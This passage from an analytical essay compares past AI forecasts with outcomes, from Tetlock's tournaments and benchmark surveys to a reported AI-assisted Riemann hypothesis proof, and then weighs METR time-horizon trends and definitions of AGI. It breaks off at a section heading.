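The most awkward problem is the lack of a baseline, the score that a simple method would have achieved on the same questions. Forecasters can build up a good record with safe predictions, such as that the world's population will stay above five billion, so without a baseline one cannot tell whether 0.76 shows skill. Fye and colleagues compared their forecasts with random ones, but their method did not convince Muehlhauser. The comparison is easier for one small study that Kott and Perconti describe. In 1981 researchers predicted that nine developments in mental health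 care would happen within 30 years and that nine others would not. They were right about 13 of the 18. Someone tossing coins would do at least that well about one time in 20, so the forecasters probably had some skill, though the sample is tiny.

Muehlhauser thought the psychologist Philip Tetlock's tournaments came closest to avoiding these faults. Tetlock wrote questions with definite answers and could compare the experts with random guessing. In his first project, accuracy fell towards chance on questions that mostly looked three to five years ahead, though by less than Muehlhauser had expected. A later project, for an American intelligence agency's tournament, identified the most accurate 2 per cent of forecasters, whom Tetlock and his collaborators called superforecasters. Most of its questions looked only one to six months ahead and were mainly about world politics, so the results don't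 establish whether superforecasters can forecast technology years ahead.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, gave superforecasters a harder test. Between June and October 2022, it brought together 169 superforecasters and experts to forecast threats to humanity and debate them with one another, according to its report *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had come due. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and biological and nuclear weapons.

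The participants badly underestimated AI progress. One question was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Three others were about benchmarks, standard tests for AI models: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

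| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |

One surprise, like the outcome Fermi gave a ten per cent chance, is weak evidence against a forecaster, but four are stronger evidence. These four outcomes were not independent, since the same general advance in AI made all of them more likely. If they had been, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. The evidence against the forecasters is therefore much weaker than those odds suggest, but all four errors were in the same direction, and the superforecasters' were larger.

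The same people who were too pessimistic about AI were too optimistic about climate technology in forecasts they made in the same few months. For the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the median forecast was $4.50 a kilogram among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts, but the actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. General pessimism about technology therefore cannot explain the participants' errors about AI.

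Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. According to the institute, this was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal. The median seems to have been slightly more accurate than the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

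The organisers had hoped to use short-range accuracy to decide whose long-range views deserved more trust, but they found no correlation between the two. The most accurate quarter of participants did not hold consistently different views from the least accurate about the risks facing humanity by 2100. This may partly reflect a shortage of data, because participants' scores were close together and only 38 questions had resolved. But for now, nobody can support a view about the rest of the century by citing the forecasters who did best in 2025.

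More results will come in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent.

### Tests and everything else

Forecasters had also made errors about benchmarks before the tournament. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, ran contests to forecast benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. Sarma and colleagues report that progress on MATH was faster than both AI experts and superforecasters expected, in "the far right tail" of their predictions. The superforecasters, whom Steinhardt had recruited through the forecasting company Hypermind, made the largest errors. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had become better at judging their own uncertainty, but the superforecasters still predicted scores that were too low.

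Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined a larger set of questions. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions from Metaculus, a website that combines the forecasts of many users, with prize money for accuracy. By June 2023, 69 of them had clear answers. Prieto found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. These errors roughly cancelled out, so the forecasts overall were neither too high nor too low.

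Prieto thought this suggested that AI improves surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its effects elsewhere lag behind. He also gave reasons to doubt this interpretation. The measure of computing power mostly covered supercomputers that run scientific simulations, and the number of papers posted in six months may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before or very soon after ChatGPT appeared.

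A survey of forecasts for 2025 provides a test of the same pattern in a year when AI was already big business. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, recruited 421 forecasters, mainly through social media and its newsletter. They were not typical of AI researchers: most of those with AI experience had five years or less, and half of all respondents expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, compared their median forecasts with the best results at the end of the year.

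| Test | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

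These forecasts were much better than those of 2022. The medians for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, and the one for SWE-Bench Verified was too high. It helped that OpenAI's o3 model soon raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 per cent, and that the organisers updated the starting figures several weeks after the survey opened. The forecasters also had to look only a year ahead. Their forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. Epoch AI thinks, based on the reasons some of them gave, that they neglected the existing trend and expected companies to avoid publicising high hacking scores.

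Outside the tests, the forecasters made large errors in both directions. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. But even from the true figure of about $6.4 billion, the growth many of them assumed, two to three times a year, would have produced at most $19.2 billion. They gave a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise from medium to high its rating of the danger that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and it did. But they expected 2 per cent of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6 per cent did.

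The revenue figure is the clearest exception to Prieto's account, since what customers pay is a measure of AI's effect on the world. The respondents expected faster progress than almost anyone else, yet they forecast only about half the actual revenue.

Respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 were slightly more accurate than those who expected them by 2030, but the difference was not statistically significant. Those who expected them by 2030 tended to forecast higher scores. But someone who believes the tests leave out most of what people do at work can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still think AGI is decades away, so a year of benchmark results does little to settle when it will arrive.

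### A superforecaster and a prize problem

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of more than 330 computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in the AI industry. It also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The institute asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. By the time of the survey, mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. The median expert put the chance at 20.4 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040. The median superforecaster put it at 20.5 per cent by 2030.

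Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel's studies, explained his own answer in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. His interviewer suggested a base rate of one solution every 25 years, because mathematicians had solved one problem since the list appeared. Mayland objected that the problems were much older than the list, about 100 years old on average, and that only one had been solved in all that time.

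The choice between these base rates makes a large difference. Seven problems, each about 100 years old, add up to 700 problem-years with one solution. At that rate, the chance of solving at least one of the six remaining problems within five years is about 4 per cent. A rate of one solution every 25 years gives about 18 per cent. Mayland's version wrongly counts the years before 2000, which could not have included a success because the Clay institute listed only unsolved problems. Including those years makes the problems look harder than the evidence shows. Neither figure accounts for AI, since both come from a period when people worked on the problems without it.

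Mayland gave a 40 per cent chance by 2030 and 80 per cent by 2040, well away from either base rate. He started from the base rate, but evidence about present systems moved him most of the way to these figures. The biggest influence was a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said at the beginning of 2025 that a solution might be a year and a half away. Mayland had to decide whether this was hype or an informed view of what the company's systems could do. He also thought there was a good chance of very powerful AI by 2040.

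He gave only 2 per cent for 2027 because of the rules. The question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution. The institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* (2018) require a solution to appear in a qualifying outlet, at least two years to pass, and mathematicians around the world to accept it before the institute will consider it. Someone would therefore have had to publish a solution by the end of 2025.

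### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with an internal version of Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, is the best known of the seven problems. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct the next day.

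AI did much more than routine work. Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. That proof relied on a technique that fails for whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he replaced the technique with a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me", and admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out.

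Hardly anyone had expected the proof so soon. According to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, some forecasters had until recently predicted that the hypothesis would remain unproved until 2035. Only a month before the proof, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had suggested that people and AI might prove it by 2050. A proof in 2026 is consistent with that, but so late a date suggests that even a mathematician who followed AI closely did not know how near the proof was. In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues had used this hypothesis as their example of a problem whose solution date nobody could predict.

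Hassabis's forecast was closer than the panel's. His year and a half from the beginning of 2025 ended in mid-2026, and a rival company produced the proof a few months later. OpenAI had also announced in September that its AI agents had resolved a version of another of the seven problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids. Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*, citing the BBC, reports that researchers have less confidence in that result. One good forecast does not show that company heads are reliable forecasters in general. In December 2024 Elon Musk called it increasingly likely that AI would exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. When the year ended, the best system still failed more than a quarter of the simple computer tasks in OSWorld.

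The panel's 20 per cent forecast has not officially been proved wrong. Alpöge posted Lean files on his own website without a proof that people can read, so the two-year wait after publication has probably not begun. For the question to resolve as yes by the end of 2030, someone would have to publish the proof in a qualifying outlet by the end of 2028, and the Clay institute would then have to accept it fairly quickly. With the Poincaré conjecture, seven years passed between publication and the institute's announcement that the conditions had been met. The institute's president has pointed out that its rules date from before modern AI, and it has not decided whether Alpöge should get the prize. But in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the institute defended the principles behind the rules and the slow pace of evaluation. The question could therefore officially resolve as no in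 2030, even though AI helped to prove the hypothesis four years earlier.

This makes the forecast for 2030 difficult to judge. Some panellists may have expected an AI proof within a year or two and given a low figure because of the rules, as Mayland himself suggested. The forecast for 2040 tells us more, because a delay of a few years matters much less. The median expert gave a 40 per cent chance that no such solution would be officially accepted by 2040, and a quarter of the experts put the chance of acceptance by then at 30 per cent or less. Fewer than 18 months after the panel began, the proof existed and a computer had checked it.

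### Forecasts for 2026 and beyond

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast scores on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to reach 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure soon after the survey closed. This may overstate the progress, because the test had only 15 problems and 33 per cent means five correct answers. Earlier models had solved three of the 15 between them, though no single model had solved more than one.

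In spring 2026 the panel forecast a broader measure, the length of software task that an AI model can complete 80 per cent of the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. For the end of the year, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR, which runs the test, published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that this was already within the range of the panel's forecasts, with more than seven months of the year left. The result was above the public's forecast and 24 minutes below the median superforecaster's.

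The superforecasters seem to have changed their outlook. In 2022 they expected slower progress in AI than the experts did, but in 2026 they expected models to manage eight-hour tasks at this success rate by 2028, while the experts expected it by 2030. The public's median was 2037.

On some questions, forecasters still rely on extending a trend. Driverless cars provided 0.27 per cent of American ride-hailing trips in late 2024. Mayland assumed the share would roughly double every year, which gave him 2.2 per cent for 2027 and 17.3 per cent for 2030. The median expert forecast 7.3 per cent for 2027. Mayland thought experts were giving too little weight to regulation and the physical work of expanding from city to city. The 2022 tournament gives some support to his method, since simple trends did as well as the participants. It also gives some support to his caution about physical technology,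 since the participants had been far too hopeful about it.

### Too high, then too low

The best-known early forecasts of AI gave dates for human-level machines that were much too early, while many recent forecasts have given dates for specific achievements that were too late or performance levels that were too low. Correcting for either group's errors would have made the other group's forecasts worse, so we can't reliably correct today's forecasts by the size of past errors.

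Minsky's 1967 forecast allowed 25 to 30 years for solving the problem of creating artificial intelligence. If the problem is still unsolved almost 60 years later, he should have at least doubled that estimate. Doubling the wait in the panel's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro would have moved the 33 per cent score from 2030 to about 2035, even though it was only weeks away. Someone who concluded from the 2022 tournament that forecasts underestimate progress, and so added 20 points to every benchmark forecast for 2025, would have been right about Cybench. But they would have predicted 60 per cent on FrontierMath, where the result was 40.7 per cent, and an impossible 108 per cent on SWE-Bench Verified.

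A correction can also go out of date, because forecasters learn. Steinhardt's machine-learning researchers improved after a year of seeing how their forecasts turned out, and in 2026 superforecasters no longer lagged behind the experts on software tasks. People who keep correcting for the 2022 error will overshoot when the forecasts already allow for it.

The two groups were also predicting different things. Minsky and Herbert Simon predicted machines that could match people at nearly everything, decades ahead. The recent forecasters who were too cautious mostly predicted scores on particular tests, a few years ahead at most. A forecaster can underestimate how fast AI will master a test and still overestimate how soon it will be able to do a whole job. The dates in most AGI forecasts from the past few years have not yet arrived, and low forecasts about tests do not by themselves show that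 those dates are too late. The Riemann hypothesis is stronger evidence of rapid progress than a benchmark, since nobody designed it as a test for machines and people had failed to prove it for 167 years. But proving it is still one kind of work, with an answer a computer can check.

Forecasts err in both directions, which is a reason to widen a forecast's range instead of moving its date. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast that a technology was 20 years away as correct if the technology arrived within 14 to 26 years. Of the forecasts they scored that looked more than ten years ahead, only about one in seven fell inside its window.

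## How distance from the goal is judged now

People who call AGI close may mean that little work remains, that progress is fast, or that it will arrive soon. One of these claims can be true while another is false. Little work may remain while nobody gets any closer, as with the writer who says in Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”* that he has "nearly finished" his book about a dozen times. If progress is fast enough, AGI may be only a few years away even though a great deal of work remains. Dividing the remaining work by the speed of progress gives the time left, but only if both figures are right and the speed stays the same.

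Researchers can use a milestone to judge how much work remains only if they know what their goal is, and AI researchers have changed their goal several times.

### Chess and later goals

When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, researchers had reached an old goal but were hardly any closer to a machine that could hold a conversation. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon had written in 1958 that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the heart of human thinking. Their guess was reasonable, because people who play chess well have to plan, weigh up positions and learn from their mistakes, and they use the same abilities elsewhere. Deep Blue won in a way that no person could, by examining about 200 million positions a second and scoring them by rules that its builders had written for chess alone. The method worked because chess has fixed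 rules, hides nothing from either player and ends in a clear result.

The term AGI caught on partly in reaction to work on single tasks. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell recalls that some researchers thought their colleagues were training computers for such tasks and had lost sight of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, found the label unfair. She says it implied that everyone else had frivolous aims, although some of those aims, such as playing games, later helped advance the field.

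The new goal was broader than chess, but Mitchell says common definitions of AGI stopped including physical tasks when machines kept struggling to handle objects. The term came to mean mastering cognitive tasks, and then doing whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. A system could meet that definition and still fail the "coffee test", often attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, which requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee.

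OpenAI's charter sets a goal of systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". It doesn't exclude manual work or specify whether "most" refers to hours, wages or kinds of job. If manual work counts and makes up more than half of the total, a system that did every office job would still fall short.

The Forecasting Research Institute gave its expert panel a much more exact definition in spring 2026. The system must be commercially available. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the job's useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The standard is what professionals could do in 2025, so any later improvement from using AI does not raise it. Including every such occupation makes the definition very demanding, because a system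 that outdid nearly all lawyers, programmers and accountants would miss the goal if it failed at one other profession.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues defined the goal by mental abilities instead of jobs in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They took ten broad abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, memory and perception, and weighted them equally. A system with the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult would score 100 per cent. They gave GPT-4 27 per cent and GPT-5 57 per cent, and found a severe weakness in storing long-term memories. These scores identify what is missing, but they do not show that 57 per cent of the work was done, since the last abilities could be the hardest to build. Some psychologists also reject the idea behind such a total. Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence,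 artificial or natural, and that some cognitive abilities conflict with others. For example, young children learn flexibly but plan badly.

An old forecast and a present claim may be about different goals. Simon's forecast for 1980 covered any work a man can do, including digging ditches. If the expert panel agreed in 2035 that AGI existed, a machine that could do all that work might still not exist. A sceptic who cites Simon against a claim about office work is comparing two different goals, and so is an enthusiast who says that today's models have proved him right.

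Sceptics and enthusiasts have both changed what counts as AGI. Sceptics stopped counting chess as a test once machines had mastered it, which made AGI look further away, while enthusiasts stopped requiring manual work, which made it look closer. Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, treat such changes as the field's successive answers to the question of what kind of thing intelligence is. Some of the changes were improvements, since chess was a poor test. But a new definition can make AGI look nearer or further away without any change in the machines.

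### Rapid progress on tasks with checkable answers

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), at METR, timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the tasks to AI models. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. The model itself may take minutes to do a task that would take a person all day.

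*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

Other tests with checkable answers show similar results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, which requires a system to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. OpenAI also says the model helped solve long-open problems in mathematics.

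Progress also seems to be speeding up. METR studied internal data at Anthropic for over two months and estimated that the company's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thinks the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. METR attributes about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, but is very uncertain about this. It saw no sign of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind several times about possible obstacles and was not confident. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment.

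The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, on a naive extrapolation from the study, full recursive self-improvement (RSI) may be less than a year away. In RSI, AI speeds up the development of better AI. He acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that obstacles could appear.

### Slower progress on ordinary work

AI does much worse at the work that companies need done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, the share of the company's research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI's agents therefore succeed about half the time on tasks of around two or three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's figure of 27 hours.

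Success rates varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring the training of a model and 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. The rise in success since March may also overstate or understate how much the agents improved, because researchers may have changed which tasks they gave them over that time.

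In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that AI's time horizon for real work, at 80 per cent success, is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Popular estimates extrapolated from test scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR measures tasks by how long they take generally skilled programmers, while someone who already knows the project can be up to ten times faster. A task that METR counts as ten hours might therefore take an OpenAI researcher one hour.

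Tests outside the companies that build the models have had similar results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that score highest on its general index of AI capability.

AI agents also struggle to meet the standard that paying clients expect. In the Remote Labor Index, agents attempt real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps, and human judges decide whether the results are at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent passed on 2.5 per cent of projects when the index began and that Anthropic's Fable 5 later passed on 15.8 per cent, which is about six times as many but still fewer than one in six.

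Models also have trouble with work that calls for judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Yet METR rates the newest models "borderline above the bar" at this task, while models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. In another of METR's tests, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish.

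### From 27 hours to a working year

A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 74 times as long as 27 hours, or about 6.2 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI models would reach a time horizon of one working year in about 22 months, in the autumn of 2028.

This calculation gives very different results depending on where one starts, how fast the horizon doubles and what length of task one chooses as the goal.

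| Starting horizon | Goal | Doubling time | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 hours (METR's tasks, 50% success) | Working year (2,000 hours) | 3.6 months | 22 months |
| 27 hours | Working year | 7 months | 43 months |
| 27 hours | Working month (167 hours) | 3.6 months | 9 months |
| 27 hours | 40-year career (80,000 hours) | 3.6 months | 42 months |
| 16 minutes (OpenAI's own work, 80% success) | Working year | 3.6 months | 46 months |
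| 16 minutes | Working year | 7 months | 90 months |

The 7-month doubling time is the average from 2019 to 2025 on METR's original tasks. The trend has sped up since then, but early in 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Much of the recent gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Companies could quickly multiply the computing power they used for it while it was a small part of their computing budget, but they can't keep doing so once it is a large part. The argument is sensible, but growth of ten times a year means doubling every 3.6 months, so METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

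Errors in the starting horizon change the forecast surprisingly little. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that plausible errors in the times humans take on tasks could make horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current pace, that would shift the date of reaching a given horizon by about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler did not test whether METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could mean the true doubling time is different.

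A stricter standard of success also makes the projected date later. In May, Anthropic's Mythos preview had a horizon of about 16 hours at 50 per cent success and just over three hours at 80 per cent. If horizons at 80 per cent stay about a fifth as long as those at 50 per cent, models will reach a horizon of one working year eight or nine months later at the stricter standard.

The extrapolation also assumes that each doubling is about as hard as the last. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that took two minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, the relationship between task length and difficulty was close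 to regular, which gives the extrapolation some support, but nobody has tested it on tasks that take a year.

Testing for a one-year horizon would be expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take over 3,200 hours of specialist time and could easily cost more than a million dollars. The same design with year-long tasks would take 100 working years. METR already relies on estimates instead of human attempts for most of its longer tasks. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an earlier version of the test, people had attempted only 5 of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more. If models reach a one-year horizon, researchers may have to infer it from other evidence.

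Most of the disagreement is about whether checkable tasks can represent all work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR acknowledged between its original tasks and real work. Unlike a manager's job, the tasks can be scored automatically, involve no other agents to work with or compete against, and seldom require economising on a limited resource, and mistakes seldom carry a penalty.

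How easily work can be checked also affects how useful a 50 per cent success rate is. If a model makes ten independent attempts at a proof, each with an even chance of success, at least one will succeed 99.9 per cent of the time, and a program can identify it. If nobody can tell a good business plan from a bad one until years later, ten attempts at the same success rate produce about five bad plans that look like good ones. The same time horizon is much more useful in mathematics than in management.

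It is also unclear why the threshold should be a year. Someone who can do any one-month project and keep track of how the projects fit together can do a year's work, so a shorter horizon might be enough. But most people are not employed to do one long task. A nurse or a sales manager responds to what other people do each day, and a longer time horizon on software tasks would not show whether a machine could do that.

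### What a record of measurements adds

Once we have measured what AI systems can do today, old forecasts add little information about how close the field is to its goal. Old measurements remain useful, because the latest result shows where the field is, but we need at least two results to know how fast it is moving.

Measurements also depend more closely on the systems than opinions do. A chief executive who needs investors may say AGI is near regardless of what the laboratory has found, but a model that cannot fix a program will fail METR's task whatever anyone hopes. METR's study of Anthropic contains both kinds of evidence. In informal polls, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, which METR treated as very weak evidence. The company's index of test results showed its models improving 1.9 times as fast as before. Only the second figure came from testing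 the models, though the two also measure different things, since speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company in proportion.

Extrapolating time horizons has produced at least one roughly accurate forecast. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, describes a forecast she made early in 2026, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She allowed for a possible speed-up and predicted 24 hours, with a range of 15 to 40. A month later a new model reached about 12 hours, and she concluded that she had guessed too low. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

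A long run of measurements can mislead if the steps on the scale are not equal. Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that no scale for AI has equal steps. A degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming, but one point on a test may represent a small improvement or an enormous one. The scores can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better.

Time horizons have the same problem when used to measure remaining work. A model with a 27-hour horizon has covered just over 1 per cent of the 2,000 hours in a working year, or 63 per cent of the distance if one counts doublings from a one-minute task. Both calculations are correct, but neither shows how much work researchers still have to do.

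The trend also depends on the measure used. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies compare models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text after its first stage of training. As Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, though they came out almost three years apart. Most of what OpenAI's models learned in that time came from later stages of training, which perplexity leaves out. Someone who followed only this measure would have thought the company had stalled, then seen a huge leap from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2.

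Companies can also improve a measure more than they improve the ability it is meant to track. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. Companies have deliberately worked on these fields, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up elsewhere.

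Chess is an extreme case. By the 1990s, decades of results showed machines steadily improving at chess, and anyone who extended the trend could have predicted roughly when one would beat the world champion. Those who used the same trend to predict when machines would think like people were mistaken, because it measured only how well machines played chess.

### Already here, or far off

People have argued since at least 2023 that AGI already exists. Their best argument starts from the original meaning of "general", a term researchers adopted to distinguish their goal from machines like Deep Blue that could do only one thing. A single model can now write software, translate, discuss medicine, learn an unfamiliar game and help to prove a famous conjecture. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI and placed ChatGPT at the first, "emerging" level, meaning it was at least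 as good as an unskilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Models have improved greatly since then. They still fail at many jobs, but so does every person, and a good surgeon who cannot design a bridge still has general intelligence.

This argument is persuasive if AGI means a system with broad abilities. It does not work for the usual definition, which requires a machine to do nearly all the cognitive work that people can do collectively. The surgeon would also fail that test, but people as a group pass it because engineers can design the bridge. Most of the consequences people expect from AGI, such as machines replacing office workers, follow only if it meets this stricter definition. By that definition, the results from Epoch AI and the Remote Labor Index show that AGI had not arrived when the tests took place.

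Those who think AGI is far off have a strong argument based on how models improve. In May, Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR's graph covers software tasks at 50 per cent success and does not measure general intelligence. He suspects that much recent progress came from adding tools such as code interpreters and automatic checks, which probably work best where answers are easy to verify. If so, fast progress on checkable work is weak evidence of progress on other work, and present methods may do badly on the work that remains.

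GPT-6.2 Astra seems to fit this description. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. People also still supply most of the important ideas at OpenAI. Its researchers in safety and the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. The last part of a job can also be the hardest to automate, and a company that automates 99 per cent of a job still needs someone to do the rest.

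The argument shows that AGI in the strict sense has not arrived. It is less successful at showing that AGI is decades away, because AI is also improving at work that is hard to check. The pass rate on the Remote Labor Index, which relies on human judges, rose sixfold. Success on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled in seven months. Naam replies that OpenAI's horizon at 80 per cent success grew much more slowly between June and October than expected from the test trend. If that continued for several years, it would be a good reason to expect a later date. One OpenAI researcher thought he was still better than the models at recognising which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure that this would last.

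### The expert panel's date

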